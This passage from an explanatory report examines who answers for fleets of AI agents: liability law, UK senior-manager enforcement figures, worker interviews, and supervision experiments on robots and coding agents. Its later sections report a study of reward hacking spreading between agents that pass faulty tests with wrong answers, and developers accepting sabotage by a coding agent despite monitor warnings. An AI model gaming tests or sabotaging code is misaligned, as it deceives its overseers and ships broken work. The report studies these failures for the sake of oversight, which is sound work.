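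It would be harder to make the developer of the AI model pay. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in the liability of model developers. Contracts may widen these gaps. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined make users responsible for an agent's output, however much the agent did on its own. A supplier that had accepted such terms might have to compensate the households without recovering anything from the developer, even if the fault lay in the model.

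### California and the autonomy defence

A California law enacted in 2025 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie explains that it applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. If a Californian household sued over a false demand, neither the supplier nor the model's developer could use that defence.

Defendants still have other defences. The supplier, for example, could argue that the letter did not cause the household's loss, that the household was partly at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen such an error. Part of the old autonomy argument may return as a claim that an agent's independent behaviour was unforeseeable. That claim may not succeed, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and wrong bills from a billing agent are easy to foresee.

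The rule removes a defence but does not require a named person to be responsible. The household must still establish that someone, usually a company, is liable.

### Firm liability, insurance and a named person

In the same example, one alternative to naming a person is to make the supplier pay $100,000 for every violation. Spending $60,000 on checking would then save the supplier $150,000, so it would have good reason to pay for the checking. It could also spend the money wherever it would do the most good, including on the tariff database, which the manager does not control.

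This works only if violations come to light. If three out of four went unnoticed, checking would save the supplier only $37,500. A court or regulator could make up for this by quadrupling the penalty, but very harsh penalties can backfire. Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of destroying a professional firm, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, can discourage its members from monitoring one another. One reason may be the same arithmetic as with the 300 agents. If any of 300 partners could bring down the firm, checking on one of them does little to save it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) accordingly treats the form of a firm's liability separately from how to divide liability between the firm and its staff.

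A company can also be judgment proof, especially if it puts its agents in a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims received some money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they cannot. In the example, an insurer that could see the checking might reduce its annual premium from $300,000 to $150,000, before overheads. Otherwise, it would charge the same whether or not the supplier checked, leaving the supplier with little reason to do so.

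Good logs could make agents easier for an insurer to observe than most human workers. Shared models are a bigger problem, because one fault could produce claims from many companies at once. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends codes for tracing such linked failures. It also recommends making service providers liable, since they are often best placed to compensate victims. Insurance may also shut out people with few assets, as Shavell points out. A small charity might have to give up a useful agent because it could not afford the premium.

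Holding a named manager liable could add to firm liability if her penalty depended on duties she could carry out. The supplier would pay for the harm, even if no one had been careless. The manager would answer for setting limits, responding to warnings and keeping complete logs, much as the pharmacist Andrew Sternberg answered for his pharmacy's drug records.

A regulator could penalise the responsible person for neglecting duties such as keeping proper logs, even if no agent had gone wrong. Suppose keeping the logs takes $5,000 worth of her effort a year and the regulator inspects one fleet in ten each year. A $100,000 penalty for missing logs would give her an expected annual loss of $10,000, so keeping them would be worthwhile. Her penalty would no longer depend on whether one of 300 agents happened to fail or all of them failed together. The supplier would also gain much less by paying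 someone to take the blame, because it would still owe $100,000 for every violation.

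## Enforcement records, surveys and interviews

A penalty for missing logs works in the earlier example because the regulator inspects one fleet in ten every year. Real regulators may act much less often. UK regulators have had power over named senior managers since March 2016, which is long enough to see how they use it.

### Investigations and penalties since 2016

The earliest figures are in the FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request about the years 2016 to 2020. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained a later set through its own request. In July 2025 the FCA published a running total for everyone subject to its conduct rules, including staff below senior managers. The periods overlap, so adding the rows would count some cases twice.

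| Period | People counted | Investigations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2016 to 2020** | Senior managers | 18 finished | 1 fine, 1 ban, 1 undertaking (a written promise to do or stop doing something), 15 without formal action |
| **2016 to 2020** | Other staff | 29 finished | 1 undertaking, 28 without formal action |
| **January 2022 to October 2024** | Senior managers | 30 finished | 2 with enforcement action, 28 without |
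| **Up to July 2025** | All staff under the conduct rules | 98 opened, of which 22 were still open | 8 fines, 6 of them with a ban |

A case that ended without formal action did not necessarily clear the person. Sometimes the FCA lacked evidence, and sometimes its supervisors dealt with the problem in another way. The last row leaves out penalties the FCA had decided on but that people could still appeal. HSF Kramer's yearly figures add up to 32 closed cases instead of 30, but the difference is too small to affect the overall pattern.

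The PRA brings its own cases. After fining Carlos Abarca over TSB's IT migration, it fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808 for failing to take reasonable steps to control the business effectively. A briefing on the legal site JD Supra counted this as only the third successful action by the PRA or the FCA against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps. Abarca's fine seems to have been the first to test what reasonable steps means, though the FCA had already fined a senior manager in 2018.

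This is partly because the FCA chose its cases badly. Its chair, Ashley Alder, told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that enforcement staff had investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door". The chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wanted at most a third of cases to end without action, but 93 percent of those against senior managers had done so since 2022. The FCA then became much more selective. It opened 12 investigations of senior managers in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one in the first ten months of 2024.

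More recent figures suggest the change helped, though they cover all the FCA's enforcement work, not just senior managers. In the year to March 2026, the FCA took action in 20 of the 36 operations it closed, compared with 34 of 81 the year before. It fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million and seven firms a total of £122 million.

Cases are still slow. Fifteen of those 36 operations had lasted five years or more. Between 2022 and July 2025 the FCA also imposed 26 sanctions on individuals under the rules that the senior managers regime replaced, because the misconduct predated the regime. A manager fined five years after a fleet of agents goes wrong may have changed jobs by then.

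The FCA can act more quickly by changing a senior manager's approval without her agreement. It could use this power to stop an executive from running part of a business before all the facts are known. It did not use the power in either of the last two financial years.

### One post in 5,000

Linklaters, another law firm, calculated that the FCA had open investigations into about 0.02 percent of senior management posts, or one in 5,000. The proportion fell sharply in late 2019 because the regime expanded to cover most of the financial industry, which added many posts. Linklaters thinks the pre-2020 figures may be a better guide to the risk at larger firms.

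Most senior managers never preside over a serious breach, so the regulator has no reason to investigate them. The 0.02 percent figure therefore doesn't show how likely a careless executive is to be caught. A better measure would be the share of serious breaches in senior managers' areas that led to a penalty, but none of these counts includes the number of breaches.

A small number of penalties does not show that the regime has failed, because it could mean either that people are following the rules or that breaches are being missed. Several firms and other respondents told the FCA they suspected something closer to the second. They said there had been too few penalties against individuals, and worried that the deterrent would weaken over time.

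The Hyatt and Sternberg cases do not show how often American licensing boards act. They are in the law reports because the engineers and the pharmacist challenged the boards' decisions in court, and a problem that no board pursued would not have led to such a judgment.

### What a rare penalty does to the manager's choice

The billing fleet example shows why the frequency of punishment matters. Under the negligence rule, a manager who skipped $60,000 worth of checking faced an average loss of $95,100 a year, so she was better off checking. That assumed the regulator always punished a careless manager after a violation. If it punished her only one time in ten, her average loss would be $9,510 and she would skip the checking. The regulator would have to punish her at least 63 percent of the time to make checking worthwhile.

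Cheaper duties can be enforced with much weaker policing. Keeping complete logs takes $5,000 worth of effort, which is worthwhile for the manager as long as the chance of the $100,000 penalty is above 5 percent. A regulator with few investigators would therefore do better to require a few inexpensive precautions, such as logs and a limit on unreviewed letters, than to threaten managers over the quality of all their checking.

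An investigation can harm the person investigated even if it ends without action. Respondents told the FCA that investigations had often taken too long, and stressed the damage they could do to people's careers and wellbeing. Executives may fear the investigation more than the fine, which for Abarca was about a tenth of a year's pay. But this fear is a clumsy way to encourage care, because when 28 of 30 investigations end without action, much of the burden falls on people whom the regulator never showed to be careless.

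Employers can also discipline their own staff. The regulator's counts would not include dismissals or lost bonuses inside firms, so the number of people penalised for neglecting their responsibilities is probably higher than those counts show. The FCA says the regime is not mainly an enforcement tool, and uses it in everyday supervision and when deciding whom to approve.

### Whether naming people changed their conduct

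In 2023 the FCA asked firms and others for their views of the regime and received 140 responses. Of these, 89 percent agreed that the regime had made it easier to hold individuals to account, and 2 percent disagreed. On whether it had improved conduct and the safety and soundness of firms, 71 percent agreed and 8 percent disagreed. Only 57 percent thought it had made it easier for firms to hold their own staff to account and discipline them.

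These are opinions from people who chose to reply, and a firm may hesitate to tell its regulator that a flagship policy has achieved nothing. The percentages are also partly the FCA's estimates, because some respondents sent letters instead of using the survey form, and the regulator had to judge from these whether they approved. Still, in the first two answers, respondents were surer that the regime helps to establish who is to blame than that it makes firms behave better.

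The regime's staggered start allows a stronger test than asking people what they think. Banks joined in March 2016, insurers in December 2018 and most other firms a year later. If naming people improves conduct, misconduct should have fallen faster at banks than at insurers between 2016 and 2018. An equal fall at both would probably have had another cause. But banks were still changing in response to the financial crisis and might have improved without the regime.

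Some respondents told the FCA that boards had become more vigilant under the regime, and that non-executive directors (board members who do not run the business) felt freer to challenge colleagues because they knew what each person was responsible for. Some also said that boards were more inclined to turn to the named person for guidance and answers.

A minority described the opposite effect. They thought some senior managers might focus on their own areas and on protecting themselves instead of working together for the firm and its customers. The electricity supplier could have this problem even with a conscientious billing manager. Someone in another department who noticed that the tariff database was out of date might do nothing, because the letters were officially the billing manager's responsibility.

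### Certificates as a formality

The evidence is less favourable for staff below senior managers. In 2025 the government asked whether the law should continue to require annual certificates of fitness, and a large majority of respondents said it should not. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that firms with many certified staff were carrying out thousands of individual assessments without clear benefit. Several respondents said the certificate had become a formality and added little to what firms already recorded.

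A small minority disagreed, arguing that certification reinforces individual accountability among less senior staff and protects customers. The consultation had only 58 responses, many of them from organisations that would save money if the requirement were removed. The government also had reason to welcome the majority's view because it wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. It concluded in April 2026, based on a decade of experience, that several of the legal requirements brought no further improvement in governance or conduct. It plans to remove certification from the legislation and let the regulators design something more flexible.

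This matters for AI because the people who approve trading algorithms, whose role is much like that of a human-of-record, are certified employees. The complaints were about certification in general, so they do not show that firms approve algorithms carelessly. But they do suggest that if a company had to name and recertify a person for each of thousands of agents, the yearly renewals could take up staff time whether or not anyone checked what the agents had been doing.

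### Who takes the posts

If personal liability frightens careful people away from senior management roles, the effect might appear in who holds them. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, examined FCA data on a selection of these roles. Between 2021 and August 2025, the number of these roles held fell by more than 7,000. The number held by people under 25 fell by 68 percent, and the number held by people aged 25 to 34 by almost 35 percent. The number of holders aged 65 or over rose by 1,000.

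The data do not include anyone's reasons, so they cannot show whether younger people are refusing the job. Firms may have closed, merged or reorganised, and some holders grew older in the same post. An older group may also be more experienced. The FCA heard conflicting views about recruitment from abroad. A few respondents thought personal accountability might deter candidates, while many thought it helped to attract people willing to accept the responsibility.

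The Treasury Committee heard that senior managers were finding it difficult to assess the risks of AI models, and that the models' lack of explainability made it harder for them to show that they understood and controlled the risks in their areas. Some much more junior bank employees have the same difficulty every day when they deal with customers.

### Explaining a decision the system made

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly used AI systems in their jobs. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at work, where the workers demonstrated the systems. How much power the workers had over the AI depended on the job.

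The six doctors' systems suggested diagnoses or flagged possible problems on scans, but the doctors made the final decision. They mainly wanted to know when to distrust the software. One radiologist, for example, wanted a warning when the quality of a scan might be limiting the software's performance.

The five finance workers had no such power. Software approved or refused loans, and these bankers and loan officers had to tell the customers. One pointed out that customers do not ask the system why it turned them down: "they're asking me". Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record".

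The workers found the system's decisions hard to explain because they often did not know the reasons. A loan officer recalled that the system approved one of two friends in very similar circumstances and refused the other, to whom he could offer only an apology. Two branch managers described customers who went bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had missed something important about these customers, but they had little opportunity to record the circumstances in it or change the result.

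Everyone expected the remaining five workers to follow the AI's output, whether it was a shift schedule or a hiring recommendation. A recruiting director could reject the AI's recommendation, but he then had to explain why to his team, whereas nobody had to explain accepting it. This supports Adam Schiavi's argument that a human-of-record should be able to stop an agent without giving a reason. A tired manager will probably let the billing fleet run if only stopping it requires a written justification.

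Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the general problem that workers still answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. If an outcome is bad enough that people look for someone to blame, the worker can become a moral crumple zone.

A study of five finance workers can show that this situation exists, but not how common it is. All five worked in lending, so it is impossible to tell how much of their frustration came from having to explain an AI's decisions and how much from peculiarities of the loan business. The study also included no customers, software designers or executives. Executives might have said that bankers using their own judgement under the old system treated similar customers just as inconsistently.

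The finance workers had not chosen the software or written its instructions. The billing manager has more to answer for because she decided what her agents should do and when to start them. But her employer could easily put somebody in the finance workers' position by registering a customer service assistant as the human-of-record for agents that another department had set up.

### Invented reasons at a German bank

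The finance workers wanted better explanations from the AI, but the loan consultants in *Let Me Explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) already had written reasons for each rejection and hid them. The study combined long periods of observation in three workplaces. One was a German bank with about 135,000 employees, where Mayer spent around 31 days watching loan consultants at work between 2019 and 2025. She also held 70 interviews and informal conversations, 55 with consultants and 15 with customers.

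Consultants at the bank once had considerable discretion. In a borderline case, they could grant a loan at a higher interest rate. In 2017 the bank handed these decisions to an AI tool, and consultants only had to enter the customer's data and click a button. If the tool rejected the application, it produced a page of bullet points giving approximate reasons.

The consultants often found this page baffling. One could not understand how an applicant with an above-average income and no debts could have an "unstable financial situation". Consultants kept the screen turned away from customers and gave their own reasons instead of the tool's. They might cite a new income threshold or a poor credit history, whether or not it was among the tool's reasons. One said it was convenient to attribute a rejection to inflation or the currency market, and asked, "How should the customer know?"

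In one meeting that Mayer observed, the consultant told a customer that his credit history was the problem. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be an entry the customer did not know about, and the customer gave up, still puzzled.

The consultants presented the AI's decisions as their own mainly to protect their jobs. If customers learned that a machine made the decisions, they might apply online and stop coming to the branch. Better explanations from the AI would not necessarily remove that motive.

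Nothing in the consultants' work corrected the habit. Most customers applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years and assumed the consultant knew best. Dissatisfied customers tried another bank.

At a plant-breeding company with about 3,000 employees, the experts were seed sorters who constantly had to explain an AI tool's choice of seeds to the same supply chain managers. At first they too hid the tool's output, and answered questions with vague remarks about the colour of the seeds. But the managers kept raising questions and objections, and the sorters gradually began to use the output in these conversations.

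By contrast, recruiters at a consumer goods company showed senior managers the AI's graphs and personality scores for each candidate from the start. The managers knew something about hiring and doubted that the recruiters' judgement was special, so the recruiters had less to gain by presenting the choice as their own.

Mayer and colleagues studied how experts keep their authority, not legal liability, and three workplaces are too few to establish how often employees invent reasons. Still, their account of the bank suggests that a human-of-record might give a regulator invented reasons. The loan consultants could answer questions fluently, as California expects of an engineer in responsible charge, but some of their answers had nothing to do with the actual decision.

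California's test is harder to bluff through because other engineers in the same field ask the questions. A regulator examining the billing manager would need similar expertise, and should also compare her account with the logs. If she blamed the 90 letters on a temporary fault in the letter system, the logs of what the batch agent had read would show that it had used a discontinued tariff. Regular contact would also help, because a manager has more reason to be candid if she expects to see the same inspector next year.

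### Treating an agent as a colleague

People may also take less responsibility when their employer presents an agent as a member of staff. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report a study by the consultancy BCG of more than 1,200 managers. The managers identified 18 percent fewer errors in the AI's work when the study framed the AI as an employee.

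They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability for errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. Nearly all the responsibility taken off individuals seems to have gone to software, which cannot lose a licence or a job. Kropp told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process", and that companies should not let people mentally shift the responsibility to the AI.

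BCG advises companies on how to adopt AI, so it benefits if they conclude that they need to redesign their work. The study also measured how managers responded to a description, and the effect might shrink once they had used an agent for months and learned its weaknesses. But the drop in the number of errors managers found is harder to dismiss than a change in their opinions, because it reflects what they did.

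This is a difficulty for proposals to give every agent an identity and a place in a company's directory. An agent needs an ID so that people can trace its letters, but the ID can be a number. A first name, a job title and a box on the organisation chart don't make the letters easier to trace, and they could make the agent's human-of-record less attentive. Calling a supervising agent a "manager" would probably make the problem worse.

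### One owner or a division of powers

Advice to organisations differs on how much naming a responsible person can achieve. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends that an organisation record one person, rather than a committee, as the owner of each AI system, and hold that person responsible for how well it works and for what goes wrong. It also recommends that users decide, before using the system, which tasks require a human to approve the AI's decisions and which require only a human supervisor who can intervene.

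Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, written for the workplace research organisation Catalyst, agrees that spreading responsibility without a plan is risky. But she thinks good governance depends less on naming an owner than on deciding who has the power to make which decisions, and on reflecting this in managers' authority and in how the organisation judges performance. *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG advise combining a named human for every decision with shared responsibility.

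Smith's view fits the interviews better. The German consultants and the American finance workers knew exactly which conversations they had to conduct, but they had no authority to change the result, and listing their names in a register would not have given them any. RAND's objection to committees is also sound, since Microsoft's directory allows a single agent to have up to 100 sponsors.

Naming a human for every decision means little when one person starts the whole fleet. The billing manager's name would appear in the log beside every request her agents made, but she would know no more about any of those requests. The supplier would do better to name her once, as the person who decides how many final demands can go out before someone reads them, and to name someone else to keep the tariff database up to date. Either could then have prevented the 90 letters, and an investigator would know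 what to ask each person.

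## Experiments on how many automated systems one person can supervise

The billing manager went home without checking any of her 300 agents, but even if she had stayed all night, there would have been a limit to how many she could supervise. Robotics researchers were estimating that limit in the early 2000s, when they hoped to put one person in charge of several robots or drones. Their machines were much less capable than today's AI agents, but their basic formula needs only two measurements, and a company could take both for its own fleet.

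### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term "fan-out" (FO) for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable (neglect tolerance, NT) and on roughly how long a person needs to deal with it each time (interaction effort, IE):

FO = (IE + NT) / IE = NT / IE + 1

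If an agent needs five minutes of attention after every 55 minutes of working alone, its supervisor can give 11 similar agents five minutes each while it works. The limit is therefore 55/5 + 1, or 12 agents.

One person supervising 300 agents at five minutes each would need every agent to run safely for 299 × 5 minutes, or about 25 hours, between interventions. If she divided an eight-hour day equally among them, each would get 96 seconds.

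Even at the limit of 12 agents, she has no time to think about anything else. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. To stay below that level, she could supervise at most eight agents.

Cummings and Mitchell add the time a machine spends waiting for help to the interaction time in the formula. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. If each agent in the example waited five minutes, the limit would fall from 12 to 55/10 + 1, or 6.5.

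In a simulation where each operator supervised four drones, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number that one person could supervise by up to 67 percent. The drones waited mainly because operators did not notice that they were needed. The prediction still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated version, where the software acted unless the operator objected.

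Interaction effort also tends to grow with the fleet, because the supervisor has to choose which machine to help and then work out what it was doing. Software can choose for her, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security guard whose screen always shows the camera with the most movement, so that in a windstorm the guard sees mostly trees.

Neglect tolerance is also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first timed how long simulated robots could keep going alone, but this overestimated how long people left them alone, because users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to solve a problem. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated how many robots a person could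 handle.

The formula suits a robot that gets stuck behind a rock and waits for help. The billing agent that misread the tariff never got stuck and could have kept working for days. But it was safe to leave unattended only until just before it sent its first letter, because no five-minute intervention could have recalled the letters.

### Robots, drones and missiles

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested 12 people, who each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Each team had eight minutes to get objects out of a maze, which then "blew up" with any robots still inside. The operator chose each robot's destination and had to find a city on a map before the robot could pick up its object. The map search stood in for work such as identifying something on a video feed.

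The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. But operators lost more robots in teams of six or eight than in smaller teams, so the best size was between four and six. Operators also became worse at choosing which robot to help next as the team grew.

None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently gave the right team size. Olsen and Goodrich's formula gave higher answers when the measurements came from larger teams, partly because people with only two robots kept interfering with them. Adding waiting time made the predictions steadier but too low. The formula can show that 300 agents are far too many if each needs five minutes an hour, but it is too imprecise for choosing between 10 agents and 12.

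The number of systems one person can supervise also depends on how much of the work the software does. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared the maximum number of vehicles that one person had controlled effectively in each of several simulator experiments.

| What the software did | Most vehicles per person |
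|---|---|
| **Kept the aircraft stable in flight** | 1 |
| **Also steered the route or gave alerts** | 2 |
| **Suggested routes and actions, mostly for the operator to approve** | 4 to 5 |
| **Did all the navigation, leaving the operator to set or approve goals** | 8 to 12 |

The 12 were Tomahawk missiles, which fly one way and leave little time to intervene. In most of the experiments, expert observers judged whether the operator's performance was acceptable, so the numbers aren't based on a common error rate.

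One person has since directed a much larger group. In November 2021, two trained commanders took shifts directing about 100 ground robots and drones through a mock town at an American army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can. They estimated the commanders' workload 12,181 times from measurements taken during the missions, and only 3.2 percent of the estimates showed overload.

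The team prepared mission plans in advance. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset chose tactics, such as watching the outside of a building, rather than controlling the robots one by one. Software then picked nearby robots with suitable equipment. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play in American football.

The billing manager's ten instructions were much like the commanders' plays. The swarm exercise is good evidence that a trained person can direct 100 machines in groups without constant overload. But Adams and colleagues measured workload and mission success, not how many mistakes the commanders noticed. A swarm can still complete its mission by replacing a robot whose battery runs low, but the 90 households gained nothing from the other 299 agents working properly.

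### Boredom and over-reliance

A fleet that rarely needs help can also be hard to supervise. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of research on this problem. Reliable automation makes people complacent, so they monitor it less, and it takes away the routine practice that would help them step in when it fails.

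Psychologists call it "automation bias" when people rely on a system's recommendations without checking them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a drone simulation in which the software's proposals were usually right. Operators got used to accepting them automatically, and with more automation they attacked more things that weren't targets.

The same review discusses the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the Iraq war, killing three people. The system fired unless its operators vetoed the computer's decision within about 15 seconds. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training on a very complex system. Blaming automation bias alone would be unfair to them, because they had little else to rely on.

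Requiring approval for each action can work better than offering a veto. In one set of experiments with up to four drones, performance was best with approval, and operators understood the situation best. But approval creates much more work as the fleet grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Reflexive approval can go unnoticed long before it lets a serious failure through.

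### People supervising AI agents

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they either ran general checks that could not expose the fault or misread the evidence when they found it.

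In interviews beforehand, some regular AI users said they relaxed after a few successes. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others deliberately checked less when the task did not matter much, which is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly.

This experiment tested human oversight under fairly favourable conditions, because each participant was present and had only one agent to watch. The 90 final demands were also a silent defect, since nothing visibly failed overnight. The manager had ten summaries to read instead of one piece of code.

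Experienced developers seem to choose small fleets when they intend to follow the work. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually had three sessions open. Each developer's maximum was generally between three and eight sessions at once, though one described sending small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

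Reading speed is part of the reason. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. At the average speed of 238 words a minute, a person could read about 380 words in the 96 seconds available for each of 300 agents.

A supervisor can read less if she knows which work to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which people reviewed part of two AI systems' work to bring each system up to 76 percent reliability. Without review, the systems' accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but one needed review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

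For 300 agents at five minutes per review, reviewing would take 9.8 hours with the first system and 7.4 hours with the second, so only the second would fit into one person's working day. A company choosing a system by its accuracy alone could miss this. The target of 76 percent reliability was also modest, because it still leaves almost a quarter of the work wrong.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it works, because reviewing its output cannot reliably catch its errors. The argument is strong when nobody can undo the agent's actions.

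### Summaries, alerts and AI assistants

Long and colleagues built a dashboard to make this supervision easier. It helps a developer divide up the work, records what each agent does and points out agents that need attention. Sixteen developers did similar short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment.

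Participants also said that keeping track of the agents took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred the dashboard to their usual arrangement. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that was going wrong. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The clearest gain was in how much work they did, which might encourage an employer to give each person more agents.

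Better summaries can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing the work of AI agents that operate a computer. People using it found errors faster and were more confident in their judgements, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A regulator should hesitate to treat a good dashboard as proof that a manager took reasonable steps.

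People do not always act on alerts. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the warning. People may do better with unintentional errors, because some of the sabotage came with a plausible cover story.

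AI agents can do some of the checking. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person worked with several agents, including a "team lead". The lead introduced 45 to 61 percent of the errors and caught 41 to 48 percent, including many of its own. Of the errors caught by someone other than whoever made them, the human often caught about as many as the lead did.

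The agents were good at finding problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. A billing fleet could divide the work similarly. A checking agent could compare every tariff code with the current list, and a person might notice that 90 final demands from one batch looked suspicious. However, the X-ray figures count only errors that someone corrected, so they don't show how many the whole team missed.

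### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can read one another's work may copy misconduct as well as good ideas. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments used six AI models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

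Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and required the agent to report any task it could not complete. An agent cheated if, for example, its code simply returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Among agents that saw in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

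These rates are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. The other OpenAI models also copied cheats, some less often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Choosing a suitable model might therefore prevent more copying than a human supervisor could.

Some teams started cheating without an example to copy: 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Single agents who received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. A manager who tells her agents how the company will score their work could accidentally encourage the same behaviour.

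Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one marked as accepted in the shared record. A supervisor who finds bad work should therefore stop the system from accepting it and warn the other agents quickly. Vaid suggests testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would also help.

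Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in every network. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

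All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore don't show how often such outbreaks begin in fleets in actual use. The billing agents also handled separate batches, so they would have had little to copy unless the supplier gave them shared notes.

Misconduct that spreads among agents does more harm but is easier to find. A random check of 15 of the 300 agents' records would probably miss a single bad agent. If 30 percent of the agents were cheating, the check would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, though the manager would still have to recognise the cheating.

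### Months of real responsibility

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of AI oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of performance. The studies also tend to be short. Crandall and Cummings paid their participants $10 an hour, with a $100 gift certificate for the highest scorer, and nobody risked a job or a licence by losing a robot in the maze.

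Researchers cannot wait months for a rare mistake, so they design experiments in which the automated systems make mistakes often. At work, a billing manager might read clean reports for 200 nights before the first serious error, and by then she may have stopped looking closely. An experiment that lasts an afternoon also cannot show whether she would gradually forget how to handle a disputed account herself.

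Real responsibility could also make people better supervisors than these experiments suggest. The manager knows her tariffs and customers, and over several months she would learn which tasks her agents get wrong. She can also change the work, for example by holding final demands, whereas a participant usually has to accept the task the researcher designed. Fear of losing her job might keep her alert, or just make her overcautious.

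Her employer could find out by planting a few false demands among the held letters each month and counting how many she caught. If she caught nearly all of them with 50 agents but missed most with 300, the supplier would have good evidence for a limit below 300.

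## Fleets in operation and their incidents

Companies that run robotaxis and delivery drones have had to decide how many machines to assign to each person before better experiments were available, and lawmakers have had to decide whether that person or the company is responsible for a crash.

### One assistant for 43 robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for about 43 cars, or for somewhat fewer cars on the road, since some will have been parked or charging.

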